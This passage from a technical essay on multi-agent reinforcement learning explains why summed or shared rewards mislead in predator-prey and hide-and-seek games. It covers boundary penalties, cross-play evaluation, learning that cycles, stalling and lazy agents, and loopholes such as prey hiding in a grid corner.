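$$R_{\text{predator}}=10C,\qquad R_{\text{prey}}=-10C-B,\qquad R_{\text{total}}=20C-B$$

Four invented episodes show how little the total reveals:

| Contacts | Boundary penalties | Each predator | Prey | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 50 | −50 | 100 |
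| 10 | 100 | 100 | −200 | 100 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 100 | 50 | −150 | 0 |

The total is 100 in both of the first two episodes, although the predators made twice as many contacts in one as in the other. A total of zero can result from a perfect escape, or from an episode in which the predators touched the prey five times and the prey also spent much of its time out of bounds.

The separate rewards contain the missing information. A predator's reward divided by 10 is the number of contacts, and adding *one* predator's reward to the prey's leaves $-B$, because the contact terms cancel. This calculation also works on published results. *Hierarchical RNNs-Based Transformers MADDPG for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2021) lists a reward for each agent, and the three predators' figures are identical in every row, as the shared payment would lead one to expect. If the experiment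 used the standard rewards, the last two columns follow from the first two:

| Algorithm | Each predator | Prey | Implied penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | 0.24 | −0.51 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| RMADDPG | 0.87 | −2.07 | 1.20 | 0.54 |
| The paper's method, version T1 | 1.37 | −1.65 | 0.29 | 2.44 |
| The paper's method, version T3 | 0.81 | −1.47 | 0.66 | 0.97 |

RMADDPG's predators made about 7% more contacts than T3's, yet T3's total reward is almost 80% higher. The difference comes from the prey, which left the arena more under RMADDPG. Ranking these two algorithms by total reward would therefore mostly compare how well the prey stayed in the arena.

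The amount a contact adds to the total reward also depends on the number of predators. With $P$ predators and one prey, it is $10(P-1)$, which is 10 for two predators and 0 for one. *Learning Attentional Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Jiang and Lu, 2018) describes a version with 60 predators and 20 prey in which only the colliding predator earns the 10. In that version the contact rewards and penalties cancel exactly, so a plot of the combined reward would show only how far the prey strayed.

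Newer options also change the total. The game has moved to a package called MPE2, and its documentation, the Farama Foundation's *Simple Tag*, describes a curriculum in which the prey starts at 50% of its full speed and later moves to 75% and 100%. A faster prey is harder to touch, so the total can drop at each change of stage even though no agent has lost any skill. Another option ends the episode as soon as predators are touching every prey. With one prey, the episode ends at the first contact, so the total can't exceed 60 (three predators touching at the same step). A team that catches the prey at step 3 then earns no more than one that takes until step 24, apart from discounting. Totals from different settings aren't comparable, even when the papers all call the game simple tag or predator-prey.

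The code also includes a function that counts each predator's own contacts. Logging that count would separate catches from penalties and show whether one predator makes all the catches, which the shared reward can't show.

### Prey that leave the arena

Simple tag has no walls, unlike the Khepera robots' arena, so the obvious strategy for a prey faster than its pursuers is to keep running in one direction. The predators would never touch it, and neither side would learn much about chasing or dodging.

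To prevent this, the game charges the prey for its distance from the centre. If $x$ is the distance along one axis, the penalty per step is

$$b(x)=\begin{cases}0 & x<0.9\\ 10\,(x-0.9) & 0.9\le x<1\\ \min\!\left(e^{2x-2},\,10\right) & x\ge 1\end{cases}$$

The prey's penalty is calculated separately for the horizontal and vertical axes. On each axis, it is 0.5 per step at a distance of 0.95 from the center, about 2.7 at 1.5, about 7.4 at 2, and the full 10 from roughly 2.15 onwards. Jiang and Lu give the same formula without the cap. At a distance of 3, their penalty would be about 55 per step, compared with 10 in the current code, so if the prey ran that far a few times early in training, the penalties could dominate an average.

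The penalty fixes the game in that the prey can no longer run away forever without losing reward, but the prey can still go out of bounds. At a distance of 1.2 along one axis, it loses about 1.5 per step, so it can stay there for six steps and still lose less than it would from a single contact. If three predators are about to pin it down, which would reduce its reward by 30 per step, it loses less by briefly going out of bounds. The predators aren't penalized for following it out, but they also earn nothing for driving it out, however good their teamwork was.

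The code places every agent at random between −1 and 1 on each axis, but the penalty applies when either of the prey's coordinates exceeds 0.9 in absolute value. The prey starts inside the safe square with probability $0.9^2=0.81$, so in 19% of episodes it is penalized slightly from the start.

This makes the prey's reward hard to interpret. A return of −100 can mean ten contacts, or no contacts and 100 in other penalties. Because the prey can lose reward without any contact, logging each side's reward separately isn't enough without the contact count.

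*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic with Hierarchical Graph Attention Network* (Ryu, Shin and Park, 2020) reports the effect during training. In its version of the game, with three predators and three prey, the prey's reward was extremely negative early on because the prey fled the zone. This happened much earlier with the paper's own algorithm, HAMA, than with MADDPG. Ryu, Shin and Park assume that HAMA learned faster from the same data. If that is right, the prey's reward dropped when the prey learned to run away, and a developer who stopped the run because of the drop would have discarded the better learner.

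### MADDPG and opponents that keep changing

MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient) is an actor-critic method, so each agent has two networks. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates the return that will follow from an action, and training shifts the actor's actions in the direction that raises this estimate.

Training each agent on its own runs into trouble because the other agents are part of its environment and they keep changing. A move that worked against last week's prey may fail against today's, and stored experience goes stale. Lowe and colleagues' answer was to give the critic more information than the actor. During training, agent $i$'s critic receives the observations and actions of all $N$ agents, and it learns to match the target

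$$y_i=r_i+\gamma\,Q_i'(\mathbf{x}',a_1',\dots,a_N')$$

where $\mathbf{x}'$ stands for all agents' next observations, $a_1',\dots,a_N'$ for the actions their policies would then choose, and $Q_i'$ for a slowly updated copy of the critic. The actor still sees only its own observation, so after training the agents can act without the critics. Each agent has its own critic with its own reward, and the method therefore works when rewards conflict.

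The justification is that once all the actions are known, the policies behind them no longer affect what happens next:

$$P(s'\mid s,a_1,\dots,a_N,\pi_1,\dots,\pi_N)=P(s'\mid s,a_1,\dots,a_N)$$

This is correct, but it only covers the next state. The return also depends on what the opponents do in all later steps, which changes whenever they learn. MADDPG makes training more stable but doesn't make the reward curve easier to interpret.

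Lowe and colleagues recognised a related danger, competitive overfitting, in which an agent can develop a strong policy by adapting to its competitors' particular habits, but the policy may fail when the competitors change. They proposed training each agent as an ensemble of $K$ sub-policies and picking one at random for every episode, so that opponents can't specialise against a single one. This resembles the hall of fame from coevolution, except that the variety comes from parallel versions of an agent instead of past ones.

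### High predator scores and weak prey

*Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) plots the prey's reward and one predator's reward separately for simple tag. It describes a "constant tug-of-war" in which the predators learn to cooperate and their scores rise, then the prey learns to dodge and the predators' scores fall again. MADDPG's predators scored slightly higher than those of DQN, a method that learns the value of each action, and MADDPG's prey scored slightly lower than DQN's. The paper attributes this to MADDPG's predators having learned to cooperate better.

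MADDPG's predators may be better than DQN's, but each team faced prey trained with its own algorithm. MADDPG would produce the same pair of curves if its prey were slightly clumsier than DQN's, and the curves alone don't show which explanation is correct.

Ryu and colleagues faced the same ambiguity when, during training in the game with three prey, MADDPG's predators outscored those of their own method, HAMA. They explained that HAMA's prey had become clever enough to counter its predators, so the lower score came from a harder opponent. This explanation favors their own method and wouldn't be very convincing on its own, but they had matches they could use to check it.

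### Cross-play between algorithms

Cross-play means testing agents against opponents from other training stages, runs or algorithms. Cross-play between algorithms is much like the master tournaments in the robot experiments, and again the important comparison is between different predators facing the *same* prey.

Ryu and colleagues trained predators and prey with HAMA, with MADDPG and with MAAC, another actor-critic method, for 3 million steps each. They then played 200 test episodes with three random seeds. They added two hand-written teams of predators, one in which all three chase the same prey and one in which each chases the nearest. The entries are a predator's average score per step:

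| Predators | MADDPG's prey | MAAC's prey | HAMA's prey |
|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | 1.18 | 1.05 | 0.02 |
| MAAC | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| HAMA | 6.33 | 3.36 | 1.19 |
| All chase the same prey | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.005 |
| Each chases the nearest | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.01 |

MADDPG's and HAMA's predators scored about the same against the prey each had trained with, at 1.18 and 1.19. When the two methods swapped prey, HAMA's predators scored 6.33 and MADDPG's scored 0.02.

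The hand-written teams are the best check on the explanation for the training curve, because they were not trained by any of the three algorithms. Predators that simply chased the nearest prey earned 0.72 against MADDPG's prey and 0.01 against HAMA's. They even did slightly better against MADDPG's prey than MAAC's trained predators did. MADDPG's prey were weak, so the explanation was probably right.

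HAMA's score of 6.33 against 1.18 doesn't mean that its predators are five times as skilled, because scores rise sharply once a team can capture all three prey. In this version, a second capture of the same prey earns nothing, but capturing all three ends the episode and gives each predator 10 times the number of steps left. A team that finishes with 15 steps left receives 150 per predator.

The problem is even clearer in the ordinary game with one prey. Against their own prey, HAMA's predators scored 0.16, MADDPG's 0.30 and MAAC's 0.39, so a table of self-play results would rank HAMA last. But HAMA's predators scored highest or tied for highest against any given prey.

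But cross-play doesn't always produce a ranking. Ryu and colleagues tried a third game in which prey that huddle together can be caught only by an equally large group of predators. MADDPG's predators outscored MAAC's by 1.64 to 0.77 against MADDPG's prey, and by 1.81 to 0.71 against MAAC's prey. Against HAMA's prey, MAAC's predators did better, scoring 0.64 to MADDPG's 0.02. Anyone who had tested only against the two older methods' prey would have concluded that MADDPG's predators were clearly better than MAAC's.

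Jiang and Lu used cross-play two years earlier for ATOC, a method in which agents learn when to communicate with their neighbours. They compared it with DDPG, which has no communication, and with CommNet and BiCNet, in which all agents communicate all the time. In 30 test runs per pairing, ATOC's predators scored higher against each rival's prey than the rival's own predators did. Because the prey stays the same, the comparison is fair and is good evidence that ATOC's predators are better.

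The evidence that ATOC's prey were better is weaker. The rivals' predators scored low against them, which Jiang and Lu count in ATOC's favour, but they also note that the same predators had scored about the same against their own prey. By that comparison, ATOC's prey were about as hard to catch as the rivals' prey. Watching the games wouldn't have settled the question, because viewers couldn't tell the methods apart by eye, which is why Jiang and Lu left predator-prey out of their demonstration video.

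Anyone who wants a single number per match would do better to subtract the predators' rewards from the prey's than to add them. Under the standard rewards the difference is

$$R_{\text{prey}}-\sum R_{\text{predator}}=-10C-B-30C=-40C-B$$

and the two terms now have the same sign, so penalties can't hide contacts by cancelling them. The score still doesn't reveal whether a prey did badly because the predators caught it or because it ran off.

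Adding up conflicting rewards can also harm learning. Tian, Kladny and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-agent Actor-Critic with Time Dynamical Opponent Model*, propose TDOM-AC, an algorithm in which each agent predicts the others' behaviour by assuming that they are all trying to improve. The natural way to train such a predictor is to look for actions that raise the sum of the other agents' estimated returns, but Tian and colleagues point out that the contributions of agents with conflicting interests can cancel out. They argue that in a two-player zero-sum game, only the terms that reward randomness still provide a training signal. In simple tag, the other agents for each predator are two predators and the prey, so a contact would contribute $10+10-10$ to the sum.

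A less demanding but partial control is to train the opponents with the same algorithm in every comparison. *Cooperative and Competitive Biases for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) does this with five predators and three prey, varying the predators' algorithm but always training the prey with MADDPG. The prey's policies still differ because each set of prey learns against different predators. Prey trained against better predators may evade better, so a strong method can face a harder test. The paper uses the prey's reward to indicate how often the predators caught them, but if the usual boundary penalty applied, that reward has the ambiguity described above. The paper also reports the share of episodes in which the predators succeeded, which is easier to interpret.

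### Learning that goes round in circles

The cycles in the robot experiments involved whole strategies, such as chasing and waiting. Gradient learning can also cycle in a much simpler setting, where each player only chooses a number.

Suppose X chooses $x$ and Y chooses $y$. Y's reward is $xy$ and X's is $-xy$, so the game is zero-sum. Its Nash equilibrium is $x=y=0$. Each player now follows its own gradient with a step size of $\eta$, and both move at the same time:

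$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+\eta x_t$$

To see where this leads, take the squared distance from the equilibrium. The cross terms $-2\eta x_ty_t$ and $+2\eta x_ty_t$ cancel, which leaves

$$x_{t+1}^2+y_{t+1}^2=(1+\eta^2)\,(x_t^2+y_t^2)$$

The distance grows at every step. With $\eta=0.1$, each step multiplies it by $\sqrt{1.01}$, and 100 steps multiply it by $1.01^{50}\approx 1.64$. Starting from $x=1$, $y=0$:

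| Step | Distance from equilibrium | Y's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 25 | 1.13 | −0.62 |
| 50 | 1.28 | −0.42 |
| 75 | 1.45 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 1.64 | 1.20 |

The two players are spiralling away from the equilibrium, and Y's reward changes sign about every 16 steps. The reward averages −0.01 over the hundred steps, almost exactly the value of the game, so a smoothed training curve would look as if the players had settled at the equilibrium.

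Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't stop it. With $\eta=0.01$, a thousand steps take the players about as far round the circle, and the distance still grows by 5%.

Sidahmed and Chavdarova (2024), in *Addressing Rotational Learning Dynamics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this kind of rotation is part of why multi-agent training is so unstable and hard to reproduce. They tested two remedies from the mathematics of equilibrium problems. The extragradient method takes a trial step, computes the gradients there, and then applies them from the original position. In the $xy$ game with $\eta=0.1$, this shrinks the distance to about 0.61 of its starting value after 100 steps. Lookahead saves a snapshot of all the networks, trains normally for $k$ steps, and then moves only partway from the snapshot to the new position. Because the players are circling, a point partway along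 the straight line lies closer to the centre. With $k=10$ and a move halfway to the new position, the distance shrinks to about 0.35 of its starting value after 100 steps.

Sidahmed and Chavdarova added these methods to MADDPG and a close relative, MATD3, left everything else unchanged, and trained for 60,000 episodes. They could measure real progress in rock-paper-scissors because the equilibrium is known to be each player choosing each move a third of the time. Ordinary MADDPG eventually drifted away from that policy, while the lookahead version came close to it and stayed there.

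Judged by reward curves alone, ordinary MADDPG looked better. Its rewards levelled off at the expected value, but the agents had learned to repeat the same move and kept tying. Any opponent that noticed could have beaten them every time. With lookahead, the rewards never fully settled, but the agents mixed all three moves in nearly the right proportions. Sidahmed and Chavdarova conclude that average reward is a weaker sign of convergence than the policies themselves. They also tried using the size of the gradients, but it gave no clear indication for either method.

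They don't quite follow their own advice in physical deception, another particle world, where two agents try to mislead an adversary about which landmark is the target. They treat an adversary win rate near 50% as a sign of equilibrium, but poor policies can also produce that rate, just as they can produce a reward of zero. The standard deviations (between 0.11 and 0.27) are also too large to rank the methods.

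In simple tag nobody knows the equilibrium, so distance from it isn't available as a measure. Sidahmed and Chavdarova used cross-play instead, in a version with two predators, MATD3 as the learning algorithm and five seeds. The table gives the predators' average reward. (The caption in the paper assigns these numbers to physical deception, but the text discusses them as predator-prey results, which fits them better.)

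| | Prey trained normally | Prey trained with lookahead |
|---|---|---|
| Predators trained normally | 2.99 | 2.14 |
| Predators trained with lookahead | 7.41 | 5.44 |

Lookahead more than doubled the predators' reward against either prey. It seems to have improved the prey too, since both teams of predators scored less against the lookahead prey. But the score of the predators without lookahead fell only from 2.99 to 2.14, and the 2.99 has a standard deviation of 1.73, so that drop could easily be noise. If each method's predators had played only against their own prey, the lookahead prey would have lost 5.44 and the other prey 2.99, which would have made the prey that is probably better look much worse.

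It is less certain that rotation explains the improvement. Sidahmed and Chavdarova take lookahead's success as confirmation that training in these games rotates strongly. But averaging with an old snapshot also reduces ordinary noise, which is plentiful in multi-agent training, and the predator-prey results don't separate the two effects.

The trained MADDPG agents also played a longer episode of 50 steps. With ordinary training, only one of the two predators gave chase at the start, and the agents drifted away from the obstacles and from the prey. With lookahead or extragradient, both predators kept up the chase until the end.

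## Hunting teams that stall, idle or survive by a loophole

Simple tag's standard rewards go to every predator when any one of them touches the prey, so the MADDPG predator that hung back while its partner gave chase would have received as much reward as its partner. A team's reward doesn't show which agents produced it, how they did so, or whether they tried for more. This is true even when the prey never learns.

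### Predators that stop trying to catch

*Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which eight predators hunt eight prey. At each step, a predator can move in one of four directions, stay where it is or, if it shares a position with a prey, try to capture it. If at least two predators try to capture the same prey at once, the team receives a reward of 10, and the prey and its captors leave the game. If only one tries, the team receives a penalty, set to 0, 2 or 5. Only the predators learn, and they share one reward, so a change in their return can't come from the prey getting better or worse at escaping.

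With $J$ joint captures, $L$ lone attempts and a penalty of $p$, the undiscounted return is

$$R_{\text{team}}=10J-pL$$

Each capture uses up at least two predators, so the best possible return is 40. Some invented episodes:

| Joint captures | Lone attempts | Return, penalty 2 | Return, penalty 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | −15 |
| 4 | 8 | 24 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

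With a penalty of 5 per lone attempt, a team that catches as many prey as the rules allow but makes eight lone attempts gets the same return as a team that never attempts a capture.

Without a penalty for attempting a capture alone, all the main methods that Tao and colleagues compared learned to hunt well. As the penalty grew, the established methods avoided the capture action and their return settled near zero. The training curve of such a team could look encouraging, because untrained predators attempt captures at random, mostly alone, and are penalized. The return therefore starts below zero and rises as they learn to stop trying.

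To see why a team would give up, suppose a predator has reached a prey and a partner there will try to capture it with probability $q$. With a reward of $R$ for a joint capture, an attempt earns more than nothing on average if

$$qR-(1-q)p>0\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q>\frac{p}{R+p}$$

Here $R$ is 10, so the partner has to join more than one time in six when the penalty is 2, and more than one time in three when the penalty is 5.

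This treats waiting as free, which isn't quite right, because the whole team pays when the partner strikes alone. Waiting therefore earns $-qp$ on average, and trying is better than waiting if

$$qR-(1-q)p>-qp\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q>\frac{p}{R+2p}$$

That lowers the thresholds to one in seven and one in four.

A partner that picks among its six actions at random attempts a capture one time in six, which is often enough to make joining in worthwhile at a penalty of 2 but not at 5. In the experiments, an agent took a random action with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise the action it currently rated best, and $\varepsilon$ fell from 1 to 0.05 over the first 50,000 steps. A partner that hasn't yet learned to capture therefore attempts it with probability $\varepsilon/6$, which drops below one in seven after about 7,500 steps. From then on, waiting is the best reply to a partner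 that waits, even at a penalty of 2, so two predators that both wait have good reason to keep waiting.

Successful joint strikes, which could change the predators' preference for waiting, also become rare. Once $\varepsilon$ has reached 0.05, two predators that both prefer to wait strike together about once in 14,400 chances, while one of them strikes alone about once in 60, so they experience roughly 240 failures for every success.

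Tao and colleagues tested the role of exploration with QMIX, one of the methods that had stalled. In one version the agents acted at random throughout training, and in another $\varepsilon$ fell over a million steps instead of 50,000. Both versions learned to hunt at a penalty of 2 but still failed at 5. The thresholds predict the same pattern, but QMIX doesn't calculate exactly these averages, so I would not rely too heavily on the match.

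### How one method escaped

QMIX belongs to a family called value factorisation. It learns a value for each agent's own actions and combines these into a value for the team, under the rule that raising an agent's own value never lowers the team's. Each agent can then simply pick its own highest-valued action. The price is that an action's rank can't depend on what the partner does, and in this game it has to. At a penalty of 5, the payoffs for two predators on the same prey are:

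| | Partner captures | Partner waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Captures** | 10 | −5 |
| **Waits** | −5 | 0 |

Capturing is better than waiting in the left column and worse in the right one, but QMIX must rank the two actions in the same order in both columns. Joint attempts are so rare in its data that errors on them add almost nothing to its training loss, so it ranks waiting first.

Tao and colleagues' method, MRVF (multi-round value factorisation), chooses actions in several rounds. Suppose the first round settles on both predators waiting, which is worth 0. The second round subtracts that value from every entry in the table and replaces negative results with 0, which leaves 10 for a joint capture and 0 everywhere else. Capturing is now never worse than waiting, so the same kind of factorisation can find the joint capture. The process stops when a round brings no improvement.

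MRVF had the highest return at every penalty, including 5. WQMIX, a variant of QMIX that gives less weight to joint actions worse than the current choice, worked adequately only at the moderate penalty. Results for ResQ, which adds a correction term to the team value, fluctuated widely. MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, also did poorly when the penalty was large.

The comparison isn't entirely even, because MRVF's agents receive the joint action from the previous round before they decide again, while QMIX's agents decide alone. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that sharing the joint action can be seen as communication. However, a version of MRVF that kept the rounds but dropped the subtraction did worse than the full version under heavy penalties, so the extra information doesn't explain the whole gain.

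A count of joint and lone attempts is easy to log and would immediately expose stalling. The return alone reveals stalling only to a reader who knows that a return of 40 was possible.

### Lazy agents

A team can also hunt successfully while one of its members does nothing useful. Peter Sunehag and colleagues described this "lazy agent" problem in 2017. When one agent has learned a useful policy, a second agent's exploration can hinder the first and lower the team's reward, so the second agent learns to keep still.

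Suppose predator A catches the prey in 80% of episodes when B stays out of the way. When B first tries to help, it blocks A's path and the rate falls to 60%. A well-coordinated pair would reach 95%, but only after many episodes in which B's efforts lower the catch rate. If B stops moving, the rate returns to 80% and B still receives the full reward for each catch. The team's curve then looks respectable, and B's reward curve is identical to A's.

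This is a case of the credit assignment problem, which is the difficulty of working out which agent's actions produced a shared reward. Sunehag and colleagues' remedy was to learn a separate value for each agent such that the values add up to the team's:

$$Q_{\text{team}}=Q_1+Q_2+\dots+Q_n$$

QMIX later replaced the sum with a more flexible combination. This line of work began as a remedy for idling, but its methods stall when lone captures are penalized. COMA instead compares an agent's action with a counterfactual baseline, which is roughly the result expected if only that agent had acted differently.

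Rewarding each agent only for its own catches is the most obvious fix, and it would expose an idle predator, whose reward curve would stay at zero. But it would also give no reward to a predator that cuts off the prey's escape so that another can catch it.

### Individual and shared reward compared

Tsutsui et al. compared the two kinds of reward directly in *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning*. They wanted to know whether animals need advanced cognition to divide the work of a hunt, or whether simple learning can be enough. Lions and chimpanzees sometimes hunt this way, with some animals chasing and others lying in wait.

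They adapted the particle world behind simple tag by removing the obstacles and ending each episode at the first catch or after 30 seconds. One, two or three predators hunted a single prey, and the predators' acceleration was set to 120%, 100% or 80% of the prey's. A catch earned 1 for the predator that made it under individual reward, and 1 for every predator under shared reward. A predator lost 1 for leaving the area, and the prey lost 1 for leaving it or being caught. Each agent had its own network, which was trained for a million episodes with all the other agents treated as part of the environment.

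As in simple tag, the total reward over all agents depends on which predators are rewarded for a catch. With two predators, a catch adds 0 to the total under individual reward and 1 under shared reward, so comparing success rates and hunting times instead was sensible.

Predators at least as fast as the prey nearly always succeeded, even alone (99% of episodes), so they had little reason to cooperate. Slow predators rarely succeeded alone but did much better in groups. To see whether this was more than the effect of extra chances, Tsutsui et al. calculated how often a group would succeed if its members hunted independently. If a lone predator succeeds with probability $H_1$, then $n$ independent ones succeed with probability

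$$H_n=1-(1-H_1)^n$$

For example, if one predator succeeds in 10% of episodes, two should succeed in 19% and three in about 27%. Two predators with shared reward far exceeded this prediction, but two with individual reward did not. Three predators exceeded it under both kinds of reward, with about equal success.

"Success" here includes episodes in which the prey left the area, so the success rate combines catches with prey mistakes, much as the total reward in simple tag combines contacts with boundary penalties. This may affect the comparison between reward types less than it affects the rates themselves, but separate counts would be better.

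### Who chased and who waited

To find out what each predator was doing, Tsutsui et al. divided the area into 1,600 cells and counted how often each agent was in each cell over 1,000 test episodes. A predator that follows the prey everywhere produces a map like the prey's. The table gives the correlation between each slow predator's map and the prey's:

| | Predator 1 | Predator 2 | Predator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
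| One predator | 0.95 | – | – |
| Two, individual reward | 0.83 | 0.78 | – |
| Two, shared reward | 0.65 | 0.01 | – |
| Three, individual reward | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Three, shared reward | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.03 |

With individual reward, both members of a pair went where the prey went. With shared reward, only one did, and the other spent its time in a few small areas. Tsutsui et al. interpret the first member as a chaser and the other as a blocker that ambushes the prey.

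A lazy agent would produce much the same map as a blocker, since it also stays in one place regardless of where the prey goes. Counting touches wouldn't distinguish the two, because a good blocker may leave most of the touching to its partner. But predator 2 was probably not lazy, because the pair succeeded far more often than a lone predator, which rarely did. If predator 2 had contributed nothing, the two success rates should have been about the same.

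Tsutsui et al. also hand-coded a pair of predators in which one chased and the other waited near the top or bottom centre of the area until the prey came close. This pair behaved similarly to the learned one, so waiting in the right place can be a useful part of a hunt. It is less clear whether waiting helps in the case of the third predator in the shared-reward trio, because trios did equally well without shared rewards. A simple test would be to hold that predator still in the trained team and see how far the success rate falls.

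The predators also faced an opponent they had not trained against, prey that ten people steered with a joystick. Groups again did better than single predators. The lone predator sometimes behaved oddly, for example by staying in one place, while predators in groups rarely did. An agent can therefore stand still because the situation is unfamiliar, without having learned to be lazy.

These results support using shared reward when a task needs a role that seldom scores. Individual reward gives a blocker no credit for a catch it made possible, and the two predators that learned under it both became chasers. Sharing isn't always necessary, though. Even with individual reward, predators in the trios sometimes used the boundaries and each other's chases to cut off the prey. Sharing also means that a developer can't use the reward to tell the agents apart and needs other evidence, such as position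 maps and tests with one agent disabled.

The study's ten random seeds were different starting positions for trained agents, so its very small error bars describe variation between test episodes. They don't show how often a new training run would produce a blocker.

### Reward from an unintended source

Agents can also do well on a measure in ways its designers didn't want. Tao and colleagues point out a possible loophole in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of battles in which a team earns points for damage, kills and victory. The original code made all rewards positive, so a team could raise its return by letting regenerating enemies recover and then hitting them again. Tao and colleagues therefore kept the negative rewards.

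Even then, a team can earn a high return and still lose. In one battle the maximum is 1,000 points, with 750 for damage, 50 for kills and 200 for winning. A team that kills four of the five enemies and almost kills the last can lose with nearly 790 points. In a newer version of the benchmark, Tao and colleagues found that returns and win rates disagreed, and they argue for trusting the return because agents are trained to maximise it. That is reasonable for comparing learning algorithms, but the win rate is the better measure for anyone who wants a team that wins.

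### Coexistence in a corner of the grid

*Ecosystem Simulation for Environmental Policies using Reinforcement Learning* (Lopez Ruiz, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, describes a loophole that did appear in trained agents. Its simulator is deliberately simple, but the thesis documents the problem unusually well.

The simulation starts with 30 prey and 10 predators on a grid of 150 by 150 cells with hard walls. Prey eat grass, predators eat prey and move twice as fast, and both can reproduce or die. Each animal senses only a few local facts, such as its energy and the direction of the nearest target, which the program reduces to one of 540 states. The animals learn through tabular Q-learning, which stores a value for every action in each state. Prey and predators take turns learning while the other side's policy stays frozen.

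Lopez Ruiz then ran three saved pairs of policies for 2,000 steps with 50 random seeds each. A coexistence score between 0 and 1 combined the survival of both species with the balance between them, averaged over time.

| Saved policies | Coexistence score (mean ± SD) | Both species alive at the end | Where predators hunted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 48, cycle 2 | 0.381 ± 0.391 | 31 of 50 | across a broad area |
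| Run 48, cycle 3 | 0.370 ± 0.241 | 4 of 50 | across most of the grid |
| Run 50, cycle 3 | 0.782 ± 0.239 | 48 of 50 | near one corner |

In run 50, predators and prey survived together, but the result was useless as an ecosystem because the balance depended on the edge of the grid. Maps of where the animals spent their time showed almost all the prey packed into the bottom-right corner, with predators streaming towards them. Run 50 is still the obvious choice if judged only by the numbers. In the last cycle of run 48, predators tracked prey across the habitat much more naturally, and usually hunted them to extinction.

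The agents earned reward for things like eating and reproducing, and lost it for dying. They weren't trained on the coexistence score, so it was a by-product of prey seeking safety. There was a warning sign in the separate training rewards, as the predators' evaluation reward in run 50 fell sharply in the final phase, just before the policies that achieved the best coexistence score.

Lopez Ruiz suggests that corners protect prey because predators can approach from fewer directions. This is plausible, since a corner cell has three neighbours and a cell in the open has eight. But it doesn't explain why the prey chose one particular corner, because all four offer the same protection. The prey may also have tended to flee in one direction. Moving into a wall carries no special penalty, so such prey would end up in a corner and stay there.

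The thesis also uses a standard population model as evidence for the loophole, but this evidence is much weaker than the maps. The model, calibrated from the simulator's settings on the assumption that animals mix evenly, predicted a balance with 1.3 predators. Fitted to the best run with the corner policy, it gave 158. Lopez Ruiz attributes this 120-fold gap to crowding in the corner. But the fit for run 48's third cycle, where hunting was spread across the grid, gave 151 predators, so most of the gap must have another cause.

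Population counts at the end of a run were even less reliable than the coexistence score. One run of the corner policy finished with 321 prey and 162 predators, close to the intended two-to-one ratio, but the populations were balanced for almost none of the run. Its time-averaged score was 0.021, and it recorded only 584 kills, compared with 3,858 and 4,381 in two healthy runs.

Lopez Ruiz proposes replacing the walled grid with one that wraps around, so that an animal leaving on the right reappears on the left. Running the saved policies on such a grid, without further training, would directly test how much they depend on the corner. If coexistence collapsed there, the high score would have depended more on the shape of the grid than on the animals' ability to live together.

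## Hide-and-seek: new strategies that the reward curve does not identify

The agents in OpenAI's hide-and-seek study did well on the reward they trained on, whereas Lopez Ruiz's corner policies scored well on a measure that wasn't used in their training. The OpenAI paper, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), plots the reward of one team instead of a total over both, which avoids the cancellation problem. But the curve didn't show whether a team had learned to build a fort, steal a ramp or exploit an error in the physics, so the researchers needed other evidence to work out what the agents had learned.

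### Rules and rewards

One to three hiders and one to three seekers play in a simulated arena with random walls and rooms, two ramps and three to nine movable boxes. Agents can move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. An episode lasts 240 steps. The first 96 are a preparation phase, in which the seekers can't move and no agent receives a reward. In each of the other 144 steps, every hider gets +1 if the whole team is out of sight and −1 if a seeker sees any of them. Seekers get the opposite. An agent that strays too far outside an 18-metre square receives −10, a boundary penalty like the one in simple tag. Agents get no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

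If the hiders stay hidden for $H$ of the 144 steps and nobody leaves the arena, the undiscounted returns are

$$R_{\text{hider}}=H-(144-H)=2H-144,\qquad R_{\text{seeker}}=144-2H$$

A hider's return therefore measures how long its team stayed hidden, but not how it managed to. The sum over all agents is worse, because the teams often differ in size. With $n_h$ hiders and $n_s$ seekers it is

$$R_{\text{total}}=(n_h-n_s)(2H-144)$$

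If the hiders play perfectly, the total reward is +288 with three hiders and one seeker, and −288 with one hider and three seekers.

The agents learned by self-play with PPO. All agents, both hiders and seekers, shared one policy network, but each acted on its own observations. Agents with separate networks also reached every stage described below but needed more training data.

### Six stages

Baker and colleagues identified six stages, each a response to the one before. Their episode counts are approximate. The rises and falls in the hiders' reward for the first four stages come from *AutoDIME* (Kanitscheider and Edwards, 2022), which describes the same progression in a simpler arena with one room.

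| Stage | Total episodes | New behaviour | Hiders' reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | from the start | Seekers chase, hiders run away | falls |
| Fort building | 25 million | Hiders lock boxes together or against walls as a shelter | rises |
| Ramp use | 100 million | Seekers climb into the shelter over a ramp | falls |
| Ramp defence | 110 million | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them | rises |
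| Box surfing | 380 million | Seekers ride a box to the shelter and jump in | falls |
| Surf defence | not given | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | still falls |

The hiders' reward rose in both the second and fourth stages, although they had learned something different in each. Kanitscheider and Edwards conclude that skill progression "cannot be measured directly" from either side's reward. Kanitscheider worked on both studies.

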